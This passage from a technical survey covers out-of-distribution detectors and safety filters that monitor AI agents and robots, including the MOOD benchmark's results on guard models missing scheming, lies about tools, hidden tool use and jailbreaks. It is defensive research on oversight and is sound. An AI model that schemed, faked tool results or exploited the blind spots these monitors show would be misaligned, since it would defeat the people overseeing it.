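The simplest score is a **visit count**. In the migration example, a detector that flags any route with fewer than 50 recorded runs flags only the detour. Counts work when states repeat, but the text in a language-model agent's context almost never repeats exactly. The builder therefore has to group contexts under labels, and a broad label can group an unfamiliar situation with familiar ones.

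A **density estimate** can score states that never repeat. The builder fits a probability distribution to the recorded states, and the score is −log *p*(*s*), which is high for improbable states. The usual version for text is **perplexity**. A language model trained on the records gives each token (a word or part of one) a probability based on the tokens before it, and the perplexity of *n* tokens is

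exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)).

A perplexity of 20 means the text was as hard to predict as a choice between 20 equally likely tokens at each step. Density models are not always reliable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) cites earlier findings that such models can give unfamiliar images a higher probability than familiar ones.

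Many detectors instead measure **distance in a learned representation**. A neural network turns the state into a list of numbers *z*, called features, and the detector compares them with the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in the records. The most common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

√((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

If the features vary independently, this means measuring how many standard deviations each one is from its mean and combining the results. A state that is three standard deviations from the mean on one feature and one standard deviation on another has a distance of √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2.

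Distance from the training data can reveal an unfamiliar state only if the features reflect what is new about it. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could pick out dogs as unfamiliar. It scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network had learned features that separate cats from trucks, and these barely distinguish a dog from a cat.

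A risk model trained on unmonitored runs probably has a similar blind spot for refusals, because those runs contain none. So the detector should also receive the number of interventions so far as a direct input.

**Reconstruction error** measures how poorly a trained network rebuilds its input from a compressed or noisy copy. The network learns to rebuild inputs like those in its training records, so a large error suggests a new kind of input. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) applied this score to the actions of two simulated robots closing the lids of a box. When the box had unusual proportions, the score flagged 40% of the failed runs and none of the successful ones.

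**Ensemble disagreement** can also serve as a score for how unfamiliar a state is. If five risk models trained on the same records estimate a state's risk at 2%, 3%, 2%, 25% and 4%, the records are not enough to determine how risky it is. Agreement is weaker evidence that a state is familiar, because models with the same design and data often make the same mistake.

### Familiar states with unfamiliar actions

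All 1,000 recorded migrations start in much the same state, with a full old database and an empty new one. Suppose the monitor blocks the direct route and the agent then proposes something no recorded run tried, such as streaming live changes from one database to the other. A detector that scores only the state raises no alarm, because the records contain 1,000 visits to that state. Scoring the state and the proposed action together would show that no recorded run contains that combination. Tint makes a similar point about language models in *PROOD*: a detector that uses only the prompt misses cues in the response.

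A familiar action in a familiar state can also have an unfamiliar result. Gardille and Ahmad (2023), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, trained a model to predict a simulated car's next state from its current state and action. Their score is the average prediction error over *T* steps, *D̄*, divided by its standard error:

τ = D̄ / (σ̂ / √T).

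On the same scale from chance to perfect, the method scored 0.82 at detecting a 10% increase in the car's acceleration and 0.93 at detecting heavy rain at sunset, which made the car overestimate its distance from an obstacle. It needed about 50 steps, or five seconds of driving, to become reliable. It also cannot score an action until the result is known, so it may reveal that an import tool has started to behave differently, but it cannot flag an email before the agent sends it.

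### Setting the threshold

A distance of 3.2 may be rare in one set of records and common in another, so the builder has to set the threshold from data. **Conformal calibration** sets it using runs the builder kept out of the detector's training.

Suppose the migration team holds back 19 unmonitored runs and notes the highest score in each. The four highest of these are 3.1, 3.4, 4.0 and 5.2. To limit false alarms to a share δ of runs, the team sets the threshold at the *k*-th lowest of the *n* scores, where

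k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For a limit of 10%, *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is 4.0. If a new run comes from the same distribution as the 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It passes the threshold only if it takes one of the top two, and the chance of that is 2/20 = 10%.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express the same idea as a p-value for each new case:

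p = (1 + number of held-back scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

A run that reaches 4.5 has a p-value of (1 + 1) / 20 = 10%, so it just triggers an alarm.

The strictest possible guarantee depends on the number of held-back calibration runs. With 19 runs, the lowest possible limit is 1/20, or 5%. Agia and colleagues aimed for a 5% limit with 50 calibration runs for each simulated task but only ten for a real robot pushing a chair. Ten runs cannot guarantee a limit below 1/11, or about 9%.

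The example uses one score per run because steps within a run are not independent. Fifty steps from one migration share a database and earlier choices, so they provide much less information than 50 separate migrations. A per-step limit would also allow far more alarms per run. Agia and colleagues add up the scores over a run and calibrate on the final totals. The scores are never negative, so the total never falls, and a run that passes the threshold at any step is still above it at the end. Limiting how often the final total exceeds the threshold therefore limits false alarms at every step. The highest score so far never falls either, so the migration team can use it in the same way.

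### What the guarantee covers

Conformal calibration guarantees that

P(alarm at any point in a run | the run comes from the calibration distribution) ≤ δ.

The 10% limit on false alarms does not restrict how many unfamiliar states the detector misses. A detector that scored each run at random would meet the limit exactly and still miss 90% of unfamiliar runs.

Calibrating an alarm threshold does not limit false alarms in runs unlike the calibration data. Agia and colleagues tested three distance scores on a box-closing task, with thresholds calibrated on ordinary boxes. The scores raised false alarms in 2% to 5% of successful runs with ordinary boxes. When the box had unusual proportions, the robots succeeded 41% of the time, and all three scores flagged every successful run.

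The limit is also an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn, as Bates and colleagues stress. With 19 runs, there is about an 8% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 20%, twice the intended limit. With 999 runs, the true rate would be between 8% and 12% about 95% of the time. Bates and colleagues give a stricter calibration that holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, but it makes the detector less sensitive.

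A monitor that redirects an agent breaks the assumption that new runs resemble the calibration runs. Suppose the migration detector flags every detour and nothing else. It raises alarms in 1% of runs with the monitor off, well within the 10% limit, but in 20% with the monitor on. If the detour is safe, all of those alarms are false.

The guarantee still applies up to the first intervention, so over whole runs the alarm rate can exceed the limit by at most the share of runs with an intervention. In the migration example, the alarm rate can be at most 10% + 19% = 29%. Recalibrating on monitored runs can restore the original limit, as long as the monitor and the agent then stay the same.

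### The MOOD benchmark

Guard models classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Developers train commercial ones on such large safety datasets that a tester can rarely be sure a failure is new to the model. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own guard models on a restricted dataset. The training data in their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), includes 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe and about 534,000 general instruction-following examples. They left out seven kinds of failure and used them as test sets.

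Four of the test sets have unfamiliar prompts, which contain jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), lies about missing or failed tools, hidden tool use, and insecure code. The other three pair familiar prompts with unfamiliar responses, in which the model schemes, flatters the user to an extreme degree, or tries to control them.

The team tested a single guard model, an ensemble of five that uses the highest of their scores, and guard models combined with perplexity, Mahalanobis distance or both. The combined score is

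guard score + λ × unfamiliarity score,

where λ is as large as possible without reducing the detection of familiar unsafe conversations. Every monitor's threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives the share of conversations flagged by monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

| Test set | Guard model | Five guards | Guard + perplexity | Guard + distance | Guard + both |
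|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lies about tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
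| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar failures | 31.3% | 29.5% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Harmless Swahili (false alarms) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

The guard model caught 91% of familiar unsafe conversations but only 31% of unfamiliar ones, and adding both scores raised the latter figure to 39%. The paper reports higher averages, 38.8% and 45.7%, because it includes the familiar unsafe conversations.

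The gain is modest, but a much larger guard model did not do better. Among monitors built on Qwen2.5 models, a 1.5-billion-parameter monitor with both scores caught 29.9% of the unfamiliar failures, while a 32-billion-parameter guard model with no added score caught 28.5%. The ensemble didn't help because its five members gave very similar scores. Feng and colleagues also asked general instruction-following models to rate how safe a conversation was or how certain they were about it. These ratings alone did worse than the guard model.

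The worst results are on deception about tools, a failure that matters a great deal for agents. No monitor in the table caught even 10% of these cases. Perplexity works poorly here because it averages over the whole conversation. A faked tool call contains only a few unusual tokens, and hundreds of ordinary ones dilute them. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, 2026) presents a detector that uses information from individual tokens instead of a simple average. At thresholds that catch 95% of unfamiliar texts, it reduced false alarms from 27.8% to 5.9% on a summarisation dataset, but only from 75.2% to 68.1% on a translation dataset.

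More varied training data helped with some failures but not others. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the seven failures and tested them on the seventh. For comparison, they trained six guard models on one extra failure each and counted a case as caught if any of them flagged it. With a small Gemma model, training on all six failures together raised detection of scheming from 36% to 70%, but detection of insecure code stayed below 1% and detection of flattery fell from 50% to 43%.

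The Swahili conversations are translations of familiar safe ones. With the distance score added, the monitor flagged 98.4% of them. After the researchers added 20 Swahili examples to the detector's data, the monitor flagged only 7.6%, with no loss in average detection. A migration team could similarly add examples of detours that it has checked and found harmless.

MOOD consists of fixed conversations, none of which followed a monitor's intervention, so it is better evidence about which scores to try than about how many failures they would catch after a monitor blocks the agent.

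### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

With the distance score added, the MOOD monitor flagged nearly all the harmless Swahili and less than 2% of the insecure code. A better detector would help with the code, but Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that even a perfect one would be unsuited to catching errors. They simulated a perfect detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one, and tested it with two kinds of neural network on 27 sets of unfamiliar images.

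Such a detector has the easiest task when the unfamiliar images show objects the network has no label for, since the network must be wrong about all of them. Even then, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the tests, because those errors were on familiar images. It missed more errors when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately altered to fool the network. It also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly. One network was right about 93.7% of ordinary images and 80.4% of moderately brightened ones, so rejecting all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

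In the migration example, the familiar direct route has a 20% risk of harm, while the unfamiliar detour may be perfectly safe. An alarm from the detector means the records cannot confirm the risk estimate. This is useful to know, but it does not mean harm is likely, so the detector should supplement the risk model rather than replace it.

Li and colleagues go further, arguing that larger models, ensembles and density models do not fix the underlying problem. Their objection is strongest when the builder knows nothing about the unfamiliar cases in advance. In their image tests, measuring distance with only the most useful features improved detection considerably, but the best features for one kind of unfamiliar image worked poorly for others. Someone building a safety monitor knows more in advance, because many of the unfamiliar states will follow the monitor's own interventions. A few trial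 runs can supply examples of these states and help the builder choose features.

### Predicting violations directly

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, propose predicting safety violations directly instead of detecting unfamiliar states. They begin with a simulated cart that balances a pole. When they changed the gravity or the pole's length or mass, many runs were very unlike the training runs, but the controller often still kept the pole up, so an unfamiliarity detector would have raised needless alarms.

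Their monitor predicts the next five states from the last five. For a car, it then calculates *ρ̂*, the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle minus the minimum safe distance. It raises an alarm if *ρ̂* is less than a margin *C*, which it sets from its recent prediction errors. If the margin is meant to be too small at most a share δ of the time, the monitor adjusts a working value δₜ after each step:

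δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ).

Here *e*ₜ is 1 if the latest margin was too small and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast δₜ adjusts. A lower δₜ means a wider margin. With the team's settings of δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers δₜ by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when there is one miss for every nine successes, which is the intended 10% miss rate.

This method, called adaptive conformal prediction, works for any change in the data, but its guarantee is only an average over time. With these settings, the margin is too small on at most

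10% + 21/T

of *T* steps, where 21/*T* is a fraction. That is 20.5% for 200 steps, the maximum length of one car's run, and 11% for 2,100 steps. The misses can all come together. If 1% of steps follow an intervention, the monitor could be wrong on every one of them and still meet the 10% target.

Lin and colleagues assume a fixed, written safety rule and a monitor that knows the map, the obstacles and the system's state without error. These are strong assumptions for an agent that edits files and calls tools. The method also requires data on how each prediction turned out. Their monitor only raises alarms, so the run continues and shows whether the prediction was right. If a monitor redirects the agent, the next states show the outcome of the new path instead of the predicted one.

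The team tested the monitor on a simulated car with faulty distance sensors and on a race car with more vehicles around it than in training. In the table, recall is the share of violations the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

| Method | Faulty sensors: recall | Faulty sensors: precision | Extra vehicles: recall | Extra vehicles: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
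| Prediction without a margin | 48% | 100% | 82% | 71% |
| With an adaptive margin | 56% | 92% | 97% | 54% |
| With an adaptive margin and retraining | 94% | 76% | 98% | 59% |

With extra vehicles, the adaptive margin was nearly enough by itself, but it caused more false alarms. With faulty sensors, most of the improvement came from retraining the prediction model on the new conditions. Retraining requires data from those conditions, which a team does not have when it first switches on a monitor.

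### Testing a detector on the states that interventions produce

A team can test its detector early on old records by copying MOOD's approach. The migration team removes the ten detours, trains the detector on the other 990 runs, and checks whether it flags the ten. A detector that fails is unlikely to recognise detours after a block. Passing is weaker evidence that it will recognise them, because the recorded detours don't have a refusal in the agent's context.

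The main test is to run the agent with the monitor intervening, in a simulation or on copies of real databases. The team records the detector's score at several points after each intervention and notes whether the run ended in harm. Guérin and colleagues found that the best detector of unfamiliar images was not always the best detector of errors, so the team should directly measure how well the detector identifies harmful runs. The most important figure is how often the detector raises an alarm early enough to act on when a run is harmful but the risk model rated it as safe. The team also needs to measure the false-alarm rate in harmless runs after an intervention, since a threshold calibrated on unmonitored runs does not limit that rate.

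A useful baseline for the detector is a rule that flags every run after its first intervention. In the migration example, this rule flags all 190 redirected runs without a learned score, but it doesn't separate the harmful ones from the harmless ones. A more complicated detector is worth having only if it makes that distinction better or also finds unfamiliar states that interventions did not cause.

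The test needs more runs when harm is rare. To be 95% confident that the detector catches at least 90% of harmful detours, the team needs a trial in which it catches 29 without a miss. If 15% of redirected runs end in harm, that takes about 193 redirected runs, or roughly 1,000 trial migrations. A team that can't run that many can deliberately create harmful detours, for example by using an import tool with a known fault, but the results will then apply only to the kinds of fault the team included.

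## Keeping an agent away from unfamiliar states

By the time a detector flags an unfamiliar state, the agent may have no familiar action left. A monitor meant to keep the agent among well-recorded states therefore has to rule out the earlier actions that lead to such dead ends, even if those actions are common in the records.

### Why one step ahead is not enough

Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, gives the example of a drone flying straight towards a tree. A controller that only rules out a crash on the next step lets the drone fly on until it is too close to turn. Kang calls such a position "irrecoverable" because a crash is now unavoidable, even though it hasn't happened yet. Similarly, a state can be common in the data even though every state reachable from it is rare.

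Suppose that in the migration example the direct route and the detour both begin by freezing the old database, and that nobody can copy it to the test system after that. Of the 200 recorded runs that froze it, 190 then changed it in place and ten exported it to files. A detector that flags actions with fewer than 50 recorded runs lets the agent freeze the database. The monitor then blocks the in-place change because of its 20% risk, so the agent's only remaining option is the export, which has just ten recorded runs.

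Freezing the database is a dead end only because the monitor blocks the in-place change, which would otherwise be a familiar next step. A check for unfamiliar states should therefore count only the actions that the monitor will still allow.

*Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) uses a game on a number line to prove that looking a fixed number of steps ahead cannot guarantee that an agent stays in familiar states. The agent starts at 0 and earns more for moving right. For a planner that looks *H* steps ahead, the paper constructs records in which each of the first *H* moves to the right is common. At position *H*, the recorded player did something different almost every time, so no action there is common. A plan to move right *H* times contains only familiar steps, so it passes the check. After the first move, the records contain only further moves to the right until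 position *H*, so the agent has no familiar way back. If it had moved left at the start, it could have stayed in one position indefinitely by taking a common action. Looking further ahead helps in this game, but another set of records makes the longer plan fail in the same way.

### Lyapunov density models

A **Lyapunov density model** scores each action by the least familiar step that the agent will have to take from then on, assuming it chooses as well as possible. Let *P*(*s*, *a*) be the density of the data, or how common the state and action are in the records, and let *E*(*s*, *a*) = −log *P*(*s*, *a*) be the usual one-step score. If action *a* leads from state *s* to state *f*(*s*, *a*), the many-step score is

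G(s, a) = max{ E(s, a), minₐ′ G(f(s, a), a′) }.

The calculation starts with *G* equal to *E* and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores stop changing. On each pass, if even the best next action has a higher score than the current action, the current action's score rises to match it. Each pass accounts for one more future step.

The table applies this to the migration example, taking an action's density to be the share of runs that contain it. The cut-off of 50 runs in 1,000 corresponds to a score of −log 0.05 = 3.0.

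| Action | Recorded runs | One-step score | Many-step score, monitor off | Many-step score, monitor on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy to the test system | 800 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Freeze the old database | 200 | 1.61 | 1.66 | 4.61 |
| Change it in place | 190 | 1.66 | 1.66 | not allowed |
| Export it to files | 10 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 4.61 |

With the monitor on, freezing the database has the same score as the export that must follow it. That score is above the cut-off, so the many-step check rules out the freeze, and the agent has to copy the records to the test system instead.

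The guarantee follows from two properties of *G*. First, *G* is never lower than *E*, so an action with a score of at most −log *c* has a data density of at least *c*. Second, after any action, the agent can choose a next action whose score is no higher, so an agent that starts with an acceptable action can always find another. The second property explains the name, because a Lyapunov function in control theory is a quantity that a controller can always keep from rising. Kang and colleagues prove that the agent can stay at density *c* or above indefinitely if the scores are exact and each action has only one possible result. They also prove that no looser rule would give this guarantee.

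In practice, a neural network has to learn *G* from the same records, and Kang points out that its scores can also be wrong outside the data. The guarantee for a learned score is weaker. Training often uses a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, which gives distant steps less weight. Even without any other error, this lowers the guaranteed density at step *t* from *c* to *c*^(1/γᵗ). With γ = 0.99 and a cut-off *c* of 5%, the guaranteed density after 100 steps is about 0.03%. Errors in the learned density and the learned score lower it further.

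Kang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated hopping robot, a lunar lander and the control of a diabetic patient's blood glucose. In each task, a planner used a model learned from fixed data and could choose only plans that the score allowed. With every method at its best threshold, the many-step score gave better results on all three tasks than a one-step density score, ensemble disagreement or no limit. The experiments measured reward and failures such as falling over, so they are only indirect evidence that the agents stayed in familiar states.

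With a loose threshold, the hopping robot fell over, and with a moderate one, it hopped to its target. With a very strict threshold, it stood still, so it stayed in familiar states but did not complete the task.

### In-distribution barrier functions

Barrier functions offer another way to look further ahead. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, built a filter that works from camera images and learns only from safe demonstrations. A neural network learns a function *B* that should be positive in states like those in the demonstrations and negative everywhere else. The filter then makes the smallest change to the proposed action that satisfies

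Ḃ + α(B) ≥ 0.

This is the control barrier condition from the robot-arm experiments, with the edge of the data in place of the obstacle.

The demonstrations contain no examples of unfamiliar states, so the team generated some. They trained a model to imitate the demonstrator, picked actions the model rated improbable, and simulated each for one step. They used the resulting states as examples where *B* should be negative.

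The team tested the filter in two simulations, one of a robot in a room with an obstacle and one of a car in a corridor. The table gives the share of time the robot and the car each spent in a collision or, for the robot, outside the room. For the two comparison filters, it gives the best result among three published thresholds.

| Filter | Robot in a room | Car in a corridor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 81.0% |
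| Ensemble disagreement, one step | 42.9% | 78.6% |
| Density of the action, one step | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| In-distribution barrier function | 0.3% | 1.6% |

The barrier function also changed the proposed actions much less than the density filter did at its strictest threshold. But part of its advantage may come from the one-step filters letting the original action through unchanged when they found no acceptable action among 200 random ones. A rule to stop at that point might have prevented some of the collisions.

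Unlike an exact Lyapunov density model, this method does not guarantee that the agent will stay in familiar states. A barrier function guarantees this only if the barrier condition holds throughout the region it protects. Training encourages the condition at a finite number of recorded points, and nothing ensures that it holds between them. Castañeda and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a proof to future work.

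### UNISafe, step by step

Both of these methods only keep the agent within the states that the data covers. A monitor also has to avoid harms that appear in its records. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a safety filter called UNISafe that does both.

The filter is built on a **world model**, a neural network that learns from recorded runs how the robot's surroundings respond to its actions. It compresses each set of camera images into a list of numbers *z*, and predicts the next *z* from the current one and the action. A classifier trained on labelled failures gives each *z* a safety margin ℓ(*z*), which is negative for a failure. With the world model and the classifier, the builder can simulate runs and check them for failures without moving the robot.

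A world model can produce ordinary-looking predictions for situations that its data do not cover. In one example, a simulated car drives into a forbidden area that never appears in the data, and the model's prediction jumps to a car in a safe place. A detector that scored only the predicted state would not flag this prediction, so UNISafe scores the current state and the action together.

For the robot tasks, the score comes from five small networks that each predict the next *z* as a bell-shaped distribution, with a mean and a spread. Let *H* be the entropy of a distribution, which measures how spread out it is. The uncertainty score *u* is

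u = H(average of the five distributions) − average of the five values of H.

The subtraction removes randomness that all the networks agree on and leaves their disagreement, which is a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Take just two networks whose predictions have the same spread σ and whose means are a distance Δ apart. With the version of entropy that UNISafe uses, the score is

u = log 2 − log(1 + e^(−Δ²/4σ²)).

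If the means are 2 units apart and the spread is 1 unit, *u* is 0.38. If the spread is 10 units, the same gap gives only 0.005, because two such broad predictions overlap almost completely.

A transition counts as unfamiliar if *u* exceeds a threshold ε, which conformal calibration sets from held-out runs. UNISafe then treats unfamiliar transitions as failures by using the margin

m = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

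where κ is a positive constant. This margin is negative if the classifier reports a failure or if the transition is unfamiliar.

The next step extends the margin over the future. The safety value of a state is

V(z) = min{ m(z), maxₐ V(next z) },

which is the recursion of the Lyapunov density model with the signs reversed and known failures added. A negative value means that every available sequence of actions leads to a known failure or an unfamiliar transition. Control engineers call this calculation reachability analysis. Seo and colleagues approximate it by reinforcement learning on simulated runs inside the world model. The same training produces the fallback policy, which aims to choose the action with the highest safety value.

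While the robot is running, UNISafe checks each action the task policy proposes. If the predicted safety value is above a small positive margin, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. Seo and colleagues also have the robot stop and ask for a person when the fallback policy's own action is unfamiliar, because the filter then has no reliable way to recover.

Under this rule, the monitor would stop the migration agent's run if the usual route were unavailable, instead of sending the agent on the detour, which has ten records.

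Seo and colleagues demonstrated the halting rule on a robot arm playing Jenga, a game of pulling blocks from a tower. When they changed the colour of the target block, the uncertainty stayed below the threshold and the arm continued. It halted when the scene differed more from the training images. These individual examples do not show how often the rule would stop a robot needlessly or fail to stop it when it should.

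### The block-plucking results

In the main test, a simulated arm had to pull out the middle of three stacked blocks and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues filtered two task policies, Dreamer, which had learned by trial and error, and a diffusion policy that imitated 200 safe demonstrations. They compared UNISafe with LatentSafe, a similar filter that has no uncertainty score. The last column is the world model's average error per run, which they use as a rough measure of how unfamiliar the run was.

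| Task policy and filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | World-model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, no filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 59.3 |
| Dreamer, LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 60.2 |
| Dreamer, UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 43.1 |
| Diffusion, no filter | 52% | 44% | 4% | 89.8 |
| Diffusion, LatentSafe | 42% | 51% | 7% | 70.7 |
| Diffusion, UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% | 48.3 |

UNISafe had the fewest failures with both policies. With Dreamer, failures fell by 21 percentage points and successes rose by 14. With the diffusion policy, failures fell by 29 points but successes rose by only 5, and a rise in unfinished runs matched most of the drop in failures.

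LatentSafe made the diffusion policy fail more often than it did with no filter, but the results do not show that unfamiliar states caused the extra failures. The world model's error fell from 89.8 without the filter to 70.7 with it. If the error is a fair measure of unfamiliarity, the filtered runs were more familiar than the unfiltered ones. Both figures have margins of about 20, so even the fall is uncertain.

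The timing of the interventions is another possible cause. In a harder version of the task, with blocks of varying size, weight and friction, Seo and colleagues show an example in which LatentSafe intervened late and moved the arm abruptly, and the block fell. A fallback policy can do harm in this way even in states that its training data covers. On this harder task, UNISafe reduced failures from 52% to 22% with Dreamer and from 58% to 31% with the diffusion policy.

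The benefit of the uncertainty score depends on what the data leaves out. In a simpler test, a simulated car had to avoid an obstacle, and the data contained 1,000 expert runs that stayed well clear of it. Seo and colleagues then added random runs, some of which hit the obstacle. The table gives each filter's accuracy at classifying states as safe or unsafe, where guessing scores 50%.

| Random runs added | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
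|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentSafe | 50% | 79% | 84% | 75% | 97% | 97% |
| UNISafe | 84% | 93% | 93% | 92% | 97% | 97% |

The uncertainty score made no difference once the data contained 500 random runs, so a builder who can safely collect such runs may not need it.

UNISafe also reduced failures on a real robot arm. Seo and colleagues trained the filter on 720 Jenga runs, 90 of them failures, and then replayed 50 recorded sequences of movements that had made the tower collapse. The tower still collapsed in 82% of replays with LatentSafe, compared with 8% with UNISafe, even though they had given LatentSafe a stricter threshold to make the comparison fairer. But each replay continued with its fixed movements whatever the filter did, so the test did not measure how a person or a policy would respond to an intervention. It also could not measure how many successful games the filter would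 have spoiled, because all 50 sequences had ended in failure.

An alternative is to make the task policy itself cautious by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from its reward. In the block-plucking task, a policy trained this way failed in 63% of runs, and in 95% in the harder version. Adding UNISafe reduced those figures to 26% and 36%. A policy trained with a penalty can still take an uncertain action if the expected reward is high enough, whereas the filter overrides any action that it predicts to be unsafe.

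### Choosing the uncertainty score

Seo and colleagues also ran the block-plucking test with other scores in place of the ensemble's disagreement, using Dreamer as the task policy.

| Uncertainty score | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance between the networks' mean predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Largest spread that any network predicts | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
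| Data density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| Disagreement with shared randomness removed | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The simple variance gave slightly fewer failures than UNISafe's own score, but it left more than three times as many runs unfinished. Which is better depends on how bad a failure is compared with an unfinished task. UNISafe's score had the highest success rate and is the better general choice for this task.

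The simulated car gave clearer evidence for scoring the action as well as the state. When the records contained no failures, a filter that used the density of the state alone kept the car safe in 64% of runs. Using the density of the state and action together raised this to 77%, and using UNISafe's score raised it to 97%. The simple variance did nearly as well, at 94%, probably because the car's movements involve little randomness for UNISafe's score to separate out.

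The filter worked less well when it was trained without recorded failures and used unfamiliarity in their place. In the block-plucking task, the failure rate was 28% with Dreamer and 38% with the diffusion policy, compared with 20% and 15% for UNISafe, so records of harm are worth using when a team has them.

### When the filter blocks useful behaviour

A filter that treats every unfamiliar transition as a failure can prevent an agent from finding a better way to do its task. Such a filter would rule out the migration detour even if it were safe, so no new runs would show that it was.

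Seo and colleagues reply that the filter intervenes only where the model's predictions are uncertain, and that more data will shrink the area it forbids. They suggest using the uncertainty score to decide which new runs to collect. Huang and colleagues' experiments on robot arms also suggest that more data can shrink this area, since varied demonstrations let the arm succeed on paths it would otherwise have had to avoid.

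Later tests suggest that over-caution is a serious problem in complicated tasks. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They introduced errors by changing the world model's time step or feeding it old images. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate in these conditions, but the arm frequently stalled. The filter repeatedly classified states as unfamiliar and handed control to the fallback policy, which could not return the arm to familiar ones, so the filter's interventions appear to have kept the arm in unfamiliar states.

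Cao and Bansal's filter also left more runs unfinished when the world model was wrong. After an intervention, the task policy has to resume from wherever the fallback policy leaves it, which it was not trained to do. Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished run is usually better than a failure, because the objects stay intact and the arm can try again. This is reasonable when the task is moving a vase on a shelf, but an agent that stops halfway through a migration can leave a company without a working database.

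Some over-caution may come from the world model's representation. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, divide a filter's inputs into cells of similar states and actions. If a cell contains 99 safe transitions and one unsafe one, a filter that makes a single decision per cell must block all 100 to block the unsafe one. They call the share of safe transitions that fall in such mixed cells the overlap, and prove that this kind of filter must block at least that share to block every recorded hazard.

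They compared three safety filters in a maze where a ball had to avoid the walls and a block. The first filter used the planner's own world model. The second used a world model also trained on safety labels, a design they attribute to Seo and colleagues. The third used a separate network trained only on safety labels. The target for all three was to miss at most 2% of unsafe actions.

| Representation | Overlap | Safe actions blocked | Goals reached |
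|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 0% | 72% |
| Planner's world model | 96–97% | 30% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety network | 44–46% | 16% | 72% |

The planner's world model had discarded information about the block, although the block was visible in the camera images. Its filter could not distinguish a safe scene from a dangerous one that differed only in where the block was, so it had to be cautious in both. The separate network distinguished 86% of such pairs, but it let the ball hit a wall in 6% of episodes, more than the other two filters did. With no filter, the ball hit a wall in 37% of episodes.

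Mootz and colleagues studied known hazards in one simple maze and did not test UNISafe. Their result still gives a builder reason to check whether the filter can distinguish safe from unsafe transitions before loosening its threshold. If it can't, a looser threshold will let through both, and only a better representation would separate them.

### What the guarantees leave out

UNISafe's only formal guarantee is a limit on false alarms, which comes from conformal calibration. Seo and colleagues say this guarantee covers one component, not the safety of the whole filter. The safety value and the fallback policy are learned through reinforcement learning inside an imperfect world model, so either can be wrong even if the threshold is right. The method also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state. Their halting rule is a partial answer, but it relies on the same uncertainty score,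 so a transition that the score misses will not trigger a halt.

The filter's interventions, like those of any monitor that redirects an agent, can also break the assumption behind its calibration. Cao and Bansal note that their filter's guarantee can fail if the calibration runs contain no recovery actions. Mootz and colleagues have not yet extended their bound from random actions to a planner's actions.

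### When the whole ensemble is wrong

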